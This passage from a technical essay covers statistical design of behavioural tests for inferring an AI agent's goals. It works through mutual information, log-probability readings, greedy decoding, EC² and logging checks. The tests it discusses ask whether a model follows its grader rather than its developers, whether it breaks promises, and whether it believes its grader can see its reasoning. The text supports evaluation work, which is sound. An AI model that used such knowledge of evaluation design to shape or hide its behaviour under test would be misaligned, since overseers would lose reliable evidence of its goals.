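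That rule suits a benchmark, where the result is an average over many items and the differences between items soon outweigh the noise within each. Following it in test C would mean stopping far too early, because the investigator needs to know the agent's tendency in one situation. The International Network's guidance mainly covers what models can do and excludes evaluations of how they tend to behave. For a test of goals, the number of runs should depend on the gap between the hypotheses' predictions.

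### Reading the probabilities directly

An investigator who can see the model's action probabilities may not need to sample at all. If the agent's choice in C comes down to a single word, one query can show that "left" has a probability of 0.55, more precisely than 230 sampled runs would.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used such readings to detect when a provider had changed a model without announcing it. They sent the single letter "x", requested one word fragment in reply and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. Ten such requests to each version could reveal a change as small as one further training step, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods that compared sampled text. The readings varied between identical requests, so the team averaged them. Only 23% of the model services available to them through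 one large marketplace returned these probabilities.

A method this sensitive also picks up differences that have nothing to do with goals. A reading of 0.55 strongly favours the first hypothesis only if that hypothesis specifically predicted 0.55, rather than "somewhere around a half". Suppose each prediction in C has a standard error of 0.03, with errors that follow a bell curve. A reading of 0.55 then puts the odds at about 260 to 1. If the standard error is 0.10, the same reading gives only 1.6 to 1. More runs would not help, because they would only give a less precise estimate of the same 0.55.

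Reading the probabilities also changes how to score tests, because the outcome is now the probability itself and the agent's randomness no longer matters. When the investigator saw only one action, the policy entropy of Lopes and colleagues wrongly gave C as high a score as B. It is a suitable score now because it measures whether the predicted probabilities fall into different ranges. Test A is still useless because both hypotheses predict a probability of 0.50.

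The method is harder to use when an action takes many words. For example, a model can break its promise in countless ways, so there is no single probability to read for that action.

### Running the agent without sampling

The other way to remove the randomness is to make the agent always take its most probable action. For a language model, this usually means *greedy decoding* (running it at temperature zero). In theory, this makes C a perfect test that yields the full bit hard vote entropy assigns to it.

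The result then depends on whether each probability is above or below one half. If the predictions of 0.55 and 0.45 have a standard error of 0.10, each hypothesis is wrong about which action is more likely 31% of the time. One run gives odds of only 2.2 to 1, and a second run adds no evidence because the error persists across runs. With a standard error of 0.03, the odds are about 20 to 1, still far below the 260 to 1 from reading the probability.

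Greedy decoding can also make a good test useless. In D, if the coin-tossing agent's tie breaks to the left, both hypotheses predict the same action. The same problem would arise with the early version of the model in the promise-breaking task. Both of its copies kept the promise more often than not, so if each always did what it did most often, the difference between them would disappear.

Choosing the most probable word at each step, called greedy decoding, may not produce the most probable action. Suppose a model has promised something, and its reply can start with one of three words. The first has a 40% chance and always leads to breaking the promise. The other two have a 30% chance each and always lead to keeping it. The model then keeps its promise in 60% of sampled runs but breaks it in every greedy run.

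When two words are nearly tied, the computer's rounding can also change which one the model picks. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran six small models greedily in two common 16-bit number formats. The two formats produced different text for between 49% and 100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. In one set of 100 mathematics problems, 59 answers diverged, and in 30 of those the two leading words were exactly tied in one format where the answers first differed. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that for one 7-billion-parameter model, over 90% of answers diverged across hardware and software configurations with a 16-bit format, but 2.2% did with a 32-bit one. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that batching has a similar effect because it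 can change the order in which the computer adds numbers.

If C were a choice between two single words, errors of the size that Du and colleagues measured in their main test model could reverse a split of 50.5 to 49.5, but not one of 55 to 45. In a long answer, however, reversing an unimportant near-tie early on can change the rest of the text. On the team's set-up, repeated runs in the same format were identical down to the last bit, so repeating the test would not have revealed that rounding had decided the outcome.

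People usually deploy models with sampling on, and a model can behave very differently with sampling than with greedy decoding. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) describes a mathematics question that one model solved with greedy decoding but got wrong in 89% of 128 sampled responses. A greedy run still comes from the same trained model, so it can be evidence about the goal if the hypotheses predict greedy behaviour. But it is poor evidence of how often the deployed model will act on that goal, and it can miss behaviour that appears in one sampled run out of ten. The International Network advises evaluators to keep test conditions as close as practical to those of actual use.

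Lowering the temperature without setting it to zero is a compromise. If the agent's choice is a single draw, cutting the temperature from 1 to 0.2 raises the odds between two actions to the fifth power. In C, the probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 become 0.73 and 0.27, and the investigator needs about 10 runs instead of 230. D also separates the hypotheses better, because the first still predicts even odds while the second now gives "right" a probability close to zero.

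## When mutual information also wastes tests

Mutual information is supposed to ignore the agent's randomness, but a remark in a paper on reward design can easily be misread as a claim that it favours that randomness. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that learns which reward function a designer wants. The program shows the designer a few candidate reward functions, and the designer picks the one that produces the best behaviour. The designer is the agent, each set of candidates is a test, and the choice is the action. The remark comes just after the formula for information gain and describes a common criterion that "selects for query-dependent noise in user answers".

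Mindermann and colleagues criticize predictive entropy, the first term of the formula. The formula supports their criticism, because predictive entropy ranks the useless test A above test B. They subtract the second term for this reason, so they used mutual information.

They slightly overstate the effect of the subtraction when they add that it ensures that the designer will not, on average, be uncertain about the answer. It only ensures that uncertainty alone doesn't raise a test's score. Suppose a test has five actions, and one hypothesis predicts a uniformly random choice while the other predicts a single action. This test has an expected within-hypothesis entropy of 1.16 bits, against 0.64 for test D, yet mutual information correctly ranks it higher.

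All this assumes that the hypotheses predict the right amount of randomness.

### When the hypotheses misjudge the randomness

Suppose "left" has probability 0.95 under the first hypothesis and 0.05 under the second, but the agent is indifferent and chooses by tossing a fair coin. The test scores 0.71 bits, more than B, so the investigator runs it first. Each "left" multiplies the odds on the first hypothesis by 19 and each "right" divides them by 19, so the natural logarithm of the odds moves up or down by 2.94.

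The evidence usually doesn't cancel out, because the difference between the numbers of lefts and rights is a random walk. After 16 runs, its standard deviation is 4. A difference of 4 gives odds of 19⁴, or about 130,000 to 1, in favour of whichever hypothesis the random choices happened to support. The odds are at least that high in 45% of cases, and they are at least 361 to 1 in 80% of cases.

Stopping early does not protect against this. An investigator who stops at odds of 99 to 1 needs one outcome to lead by two. If the agent chooses like a fair coin, this takes four runs on average, and the conclusion is no better than a guess. Even if the first hypothesis is right but the agent goes left only 55% of the time, the investigator will choose the wrong goal 40% of the time.

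The sign of this failure is that the rarer action appears more often than either hypothesis predicts. The chance of seeing both actions at least four times in 16 runs is below 1% under either hypothesis, but 98% if the agent chooses by flipping a fair coin. An investigator who looks only at the final odds will miss this, because the odds only compare the hypotheses with each other, and both may have predicted the actions badly.

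The investigator can fix this by including noisier versions of each goal among the hypotheses. Suppose the investigator assigns 1% credence to the possibility that the agent tosses a coin in this test, and splits that 1% equally between the two goals. After ten lefts and six rights, the credence in coin tossing is 97%, and the odds between the goals are 1.06 to 1 instead of 130,000 to 1.

Tests like E, in which every goal favours the same action, also help because they show how often the agent departs from that action. Mindermann and colleagues warn that $\beta$, the assumed accuracy of the person answering, may need tuning to the data. They write that too low a value slows learning and a high value can lead to overfitting.

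### Information that does not answer the question

A list of hypotheses often includes distinctions that the investigator doesn't need. Suppose the question is whether a model follows its grader or its developers, and the list includes many versions of each goal that differ in ten unrelated habits, such as a liking for short file names. Each habit is equally likely to be present or absent whatever the goal, and one run of a suitable test reveals it with certainty. Each of these tests yields 1 bit about the hypotheses, while B yields 0.62. An investigator who picks tests by mutual information would therefore run ten tests of habits, which reveal nothing about the goal, before the first run of B.

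Machine-learning researchers have seen the same problem when choosing which data to label. *Active Learning under Pool Set Distribution Shift and Noisy Data* reports that BALD keeps choosing junk items irrelevant to the task, because the model still has something to learn about them. The paper proposes scoring each item by how much its label would reduce uncertainty about predictions on the kind of data the model will be used on.

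*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from reward learning. A robot collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know, and it can ask the person to rate a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. It has time for only four moves, which leaves two routes that might be best. Both routes pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the ratings of those two foods cannot affect the choice. To learn all the rewards, the robot must ask four questions, but it only needs to ask about the apple and the corn to choose a route.

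Their method first finds the two plausible policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain, then asks the question that is most informative about that difference. Like PAC-EIG, its score targets information useful for getting a job done. They considered measuring information about which policy is best, but this is hard to compute and would waste questions on choosing between policies that are almost equally good.

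An investigator who wants to predict behaviour in particular situations can instead measure how much information each test gives about that behaviour. One run of D yields 0.21 bits about the goal but only 0.15 bits about what the agent would do next in B, and nothing about what it would do in A or E. If the investigator chose ordinary training tasks, where both goals lead to the same behaviour, every test would score zero, including tests that could help identify the goal.

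An investigator can detect this failure by tracking uncertainty about the full list of hypotheses separately from uncertainty about the goal. If the first keeps falling while the second does not, the tests are measuring something other than the goal. The investigator can fix this by treating the habits as nuisance parameters and averaging over them within each goal before computing any entropy, so that all ten tests of habits score zero.

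### Tests that pay off only later

Measuring only information about the goal can undervalue a test that reveals nothing about the goal but should still be run first because it makes later tests informative. Bıyık and colleagues' stopping rule can fail for a similar reason, although in that case the first question had some value by itself. In *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) constructed a case in which the first test has no value by itself.

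Suppose an agent has one of 1,024 equally likely goals, numbered in binary. It also has a hidden switch that is equally likely to be on or off and never changes. One test reveals the switch's position. Ten others each reveal one binary digit of the goal's number, but the digit is inverted if the switch is off. Each of the remaining 1,024 tests shows whether the agent has one particular goal.

The best plan is to read the switch and then the ten digits, which takes 11 tests. But the switch is unrelated to the goal, so reading it scores zero. Reading a digit also scores zero, because until the switch is known, both answers are equally likely whatever the goal. Asking about a single goal scores about 0.011 bits. An investigator who always picks the highest-scoring test therefore asks about one goal after another, and needs about 512 tests on average.

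Counting each combination of a goal and a switch position as a separate hypothesis would solve this case, since reading the switch would then be worth a full bit. But it would bring back the problem of irrelevant habits. Golovin and colleagues show how bad that can be with $n$ hypotheses where the only question is whether the last one is true. One test settles it, but a rule that picks tests to eliminate as many hypotheses as possible scores that test the same as $n-1$ others.

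Their own rule, *EC²* (for equivalence class edge cutting), avoids both problems. It draws a line between every two hypotheses that belong to different goals and weights the line by the product of their credences. An outcome cuts a line if it rules out the hypothesis at either end. The investigator runs the test that is expected to cut the most weight per unit of cost. No line joins two versions of the same goal, so a test that can only tell those versions apart cuts no weight.

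In the example, reading the switch rules out one of the two versions of every goal, which cuts 75% of the weight. Reading a digit also cuts 75%, while asking about a single goal cuts about 0.3% on average. EC² therefore finishes in 11 tests.

It also has a guarantee that mutual information lacks. The weight a test cuts never grows as other results come in, even when the choice of tests depends on earlier answers. The team used this to prove that the expected cost is at most $2\ln(1/p_{\min})+1$ times that of the best plan, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest credence. For the 2,048 combinations in the example, the factor is about 16.

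The guarantee requires each outcome to rule hypotheses out completely, so every pattern of noise has to become a separate hypothesis, and there can be far too many of these to list. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that noise can also leave some lines uncut even after the investigator has run every test.

Golovin and colleagues therefore tested a faster approximation, which scores a test by the expected rise in the sum of the squared credences. (Tests A to E score 0, 0.362, 0.005, 0.127 and 0, the same order as with mutual information.) The task was to identify which of four economic theories describes how a person chooses between gambles. With simulated people who answered noisily, choosing questions by predictive entropy did significantly worse than choosing them at random. The approximation did significantly better than mutual information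 when the program was given the parameters of each theory, but marginally worse when it wasn't. These results only weakly support replacing mutual information in ordinary problems, where few tests act as switches.

#### Counting evidence near certainty

A different weakness appears when the investigator is almost sure. Entropy hardly changes between a credence of 0.99 and one of 0.999, although reaching the second takes a tenfold increase in the odds. Naghshvar, Javidi and Wigger (2013), in *Extrinsic Jensen–Shannon Divergence*, proposed a score that keeps counting. Mutual information compares each policy with an average that includes the policy itself. The new score leaves it out:

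$$\mathrm{EJS}_t = \sum_h p(h)\, D\Bigl(\pi_h \,\Big\|\, \sum_{h' \neq h} \frac{p(h')}{1-p(h)}\,\pi_{h'}\Bigr).$$

The new score is the expected rise in the log odds on each hypothesis against all the others, averaged over hypotheses and weighted by credence. It is never lower than mutual information. The two nearly agree when there are many hypotheses that each have little credence, because leaving one out barely changes the average prediction. When one hypothesis is almost certain, the new score approaches the rate at which evidence for that hypothesis accumulates, which is what Chernoff's rule maximises.

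At a credence of 0.99 in the first hypothesis, mutual information was higher for the mirror image of D than for D. The extrinsic score is 1.19 bits for D and 0.72 for the mirror image, so choosing by this score selects D, which will finish sooner if the first hypothesis is true.

Naghshvar, Javidi and Chaudhuri (2013), in *Noisy Bayesian Active Learning*, applied the score to questions with noisy answers. For three families of problems, they proved better limits on the number of questions than those known for Nowak's method, and their rule also needed fewer questions in simulations. They assume that the investigator knows the noise exactly and that each answer is a fresh draw. The hidden switch violates the second assumption. The score would not help with it, because reading the switch leaves every goal's credence unchanged and so scores zero here too.

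#### Planning several tests ahead

The direct remedy is to score sequences of tests instead of single tests. In the switch example, reading the switch and one digit together yields 1 bit, so an investigator who scores pairs finds the good plan. But there are about 535,000 pairs to score, and longer plans are too numerous to score without shortcuts.

Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, trained language models to plan ahead instead. One experiment has 32 diseases and 25 tests. One test reveals only which eight of the others will work, and nothing about the disease. The team trained one small model to maximise the information from its next test and another to maximise the information from its next two, with the second test counting slightly less. The second model learned to start with the test that reveals which others work.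 After one test, it made 3.1% of diagnoses correctly, against 5.2% for the first model, but after five it made 75.0% correctly, against 30.2%. The team trained each model only once, but the gap is large and the choice of first test clearly explains it.

In Twenty Questions, planning ahead helped much less. Over the next three questions, a model trained to look two questions ahead gained about 0.017 bits more per question than the one-step model. In that game there is usually a question that splits the candidates fairly evenly, so there is little need to prepare for a better one.

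If every available test scores near zero while the credences are still spread over several goals, either no test can separate those goals or one test has to be run before another becomes informative. Scoring tests in pairs can reveal that first test. Good candidates are tests of the agent's circumstances, such as checking whether the model believes that its grader can see its reasoning.

### When the true goal is not on the list

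If every hypothesis predicts the same behaviour in a test, the test scores zero, even if the agent would behave differently from that prediction. Suppose the agent has a third goal that would make it go right in test E 95% of the time. One run would probably expose the mistake, but the investigator never runs E because its score is zero. Someone who considers only the grader and the developers would likewise neglect situations in which both want the same thing, even though a model with some other goal would stand out there.

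Kriz and colleagues produced this failure on purpose. They trained a model to play Twenty Questions about animals, but used only mammals in the training games and calculated the reward from a list of 100 mammals. "Is it a mammal?" provides almost no information on that list, although it is an excellent question about animals in general. When tested on animals of all kinds, the model found the answer in 16.7% of games, compared with 41.3% for a model trained on 100 varied animals.

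The investigator can be confident even when its assumptions are wrong. When Mindermann and colleagues modeled the designer's reward as a simple weighted sum of features, although it was really more complicated, the program's uncertainty fell to a low level, but it chose poorly in new environments.

One remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis that predicts a uniform choice in every test. If it has a credence of 0.10 and the two original hypotheses share the rest, E scores 0.095 bits, because a "right" would now be evidence for the catch-all. B still scores highest, at 0.56 bits, and A still scores zero. The catch-all is only a crude stand-in for unknown goals. If the agent's real goal is an unknown one that predicts "left" in E, the run won't reveal it.

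Part of the budget is therefore also worth setting aside for tests on which all the hypotheses confidently agree. If their predictions for E are correct, the probability of two or more "rights" in three runs is only 0.7%. These tests should cover a variety of situations, since the investigator doesn't know which ones would reveal an unlisted goal.

### Do the two terms measure two kinds of uncertainty?

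Mutual information missed the third goal because it measures disagreement only among the listed hypotheses. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer and colleagues accept the formula but object more generally to reading mutual information as a measure of ignorance and the subtracted term as a measure of real randomness.

Wimmer and colleagues' main example is a coin about which an investigator knows nothing, so that every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally credible. The predictive entropy is 1 bit, of which 0.72 counts as randomness and 0.28, the mutual information, counts as ignorance. If the investigator instead knows that the coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, the mutual information rises to 1 bit, even though the investigator knows more. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather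 than lack of knowledge.

They also object that the score depends on where the credible probabilities lie. It is slightly higher if they range from 0.45 to 0.85 than if they range from 0.3 to 0.7, though both ranges are equally wide. (The exact figures are 0.043 and 0.039 bits. The paper prints the first as 0.08.)

Mutual information cannot fall when credence spreads out around the same average, because spreading out leaves the predictive entropy unchanged and can only lower the expected within-hypothesis entropy that is subtracted from it. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats a further, mistaken criticism that mutual information need not rise in this case. The example in the original paper moves the average from 0.70 to 0.50, and even there mutual information rises.

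The more practical criticism is that the subtracted term averages the randomness that the hypotheses predict, and the agent's true randomness can be higher or lower. In the coin-tossing case above, the term was 0.286 bits, while the true randomness was 1 bit. Wimmer and colleagues also trained image classifiers on growing amounts of data. The estimated randomness should have risen towards its true level, but in three of four cases it started high and fell, which suggests that part of the early estimate was uncertainty due to a lack of data.

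Most of this is harmless when choosing tests. According to a footnote in the paper, Houlsby and colleagues used mutual information for a different purpose, to reduce uncertainty about the hypotheses. One flip of the unknown coin gives less information than one flip of a coin that always lands the same way, because the second flip removes all uncertainty about the coin. An investigator who wants to measure their uncertainty about the goal should use $H(h)$, the entropy of the credences, which can be a full bit in test E while mutual information is zero.

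Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, reply that such measures need no axioms, because each follows from how one chooses to penalise wrong predictions. A logarithmic penalty gives the two entropy terms, and other penalties give other pairs. *An Isotropic Approach* prefers a pair based on variance. This resolves the objection about location but not the main objection, because the variance of the heads probability is also higher for the coin that always lands the same way, at three times its value for the unknown coin.

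The third term in Alamri and colleagues' decomposition, the KL divergence from the predictive distribution to the agent's real policy, is more important for goal inference. If the agent in E goes right 95% of the time, this term is 3.8 bits, while mutual information is zero and the within-hypothesis entropy is 0.286 bits. Neither of the other two terms reflects the error. The third term depends on the real policy, so nobody can calculate it before testing, but the observed actions provide evidence about it.

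### A routine for catching wasted tests

An investigator can detect most of these failures by logging, for every run, the chosen test's predictive entropy and expected within-hypothesis entropy. The difference between the two is the predicted information. After the run, the investigator adds how much the uncertainty about the goal actually fell and how surprising the action was, measured as $-\log_2$ of the action's predictive probability.

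The log below comes from the earlier case in which the hypotheses give "left" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 and the agent tosses a coin:

| Run | Credence in first hypothesis | Predictive entropy | Within-hypothesis entropy | Predicted information | Action | Fall in uncertainty | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | left | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.17 | right | −0.71 | 3.40 |
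| 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | right | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.17 | left | −0.71 | 3.40 |
| Total | | 2.91 | 1.15 | 1.76 | | 0 | 8.79 |

(Entropies, information and surprise are in bits. The totals come from unrounded values.)

The investigator expected to gain 1.76 bits and gained nothing. If the hypotheses are right, predicted and realised information agree on average, as Kriz and colleagues note for their training rewards. A single negative entry is little evidence of a problem, but a shortfall that persists over many runs shows that the predictions are wrong.

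Comparing information gain is not enough, because a run of luck can bring the credences close to certainty and make the realised gain look adequate. Surprise is a more reliable check. It should average out to the predictive entropy, but here it is three times as high. The surprise column would also reveal an unlisted goal, since a "right" in test E has a surprise of 4.3 bits where the investigator expected 0.29.

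Next, the investigator should check whether the same test is being chosen repeatedly. Repetition is often correct, but a useful test loses value as its results accumulate. If a test keeps ranking first while the credences in the goals barely move, the investigator should look at its two entropy terms. If the predictive entropy is high and nearly all of it is within-hypothesis entropy, something other than mutual information is probably determining the choice, or the score is an overestimate from too few simulated runs. If the predicted information is high, the test may be informative about something irrelevant to the goals, or each repetition may be returning the same fixed answer.

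Before testing the real agent, the investigator should try the whole procedure on agents whose goals are known. The simplest way is to simulate an agent from each hypothesis and record how often the procedure identifies the right goal. If the procedure stops at a credence of 0.99, about one conclusion in 100 should be wrong, and five or more errors in 100 would happen by chance less than 0.4% of the time.

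A rehearsal with simulated agents that behave exactly as the hypotheses predict can find errors in the calculation but not in the hypotheses. Some simulated agents should therefore be noisier than the hypotheses allow, and some should pursue a goal missing from the list, to check whether the problem can be detected from the log. A better rehearsal for a language model uses a real model that the investigator has trained to pursue a known goal. Højmark and colleagues, for example, trained one to please OpenAI's leadership. Testing it revealed a flaw in their simpler test design that no simulation built on their own assumptions would have shown.
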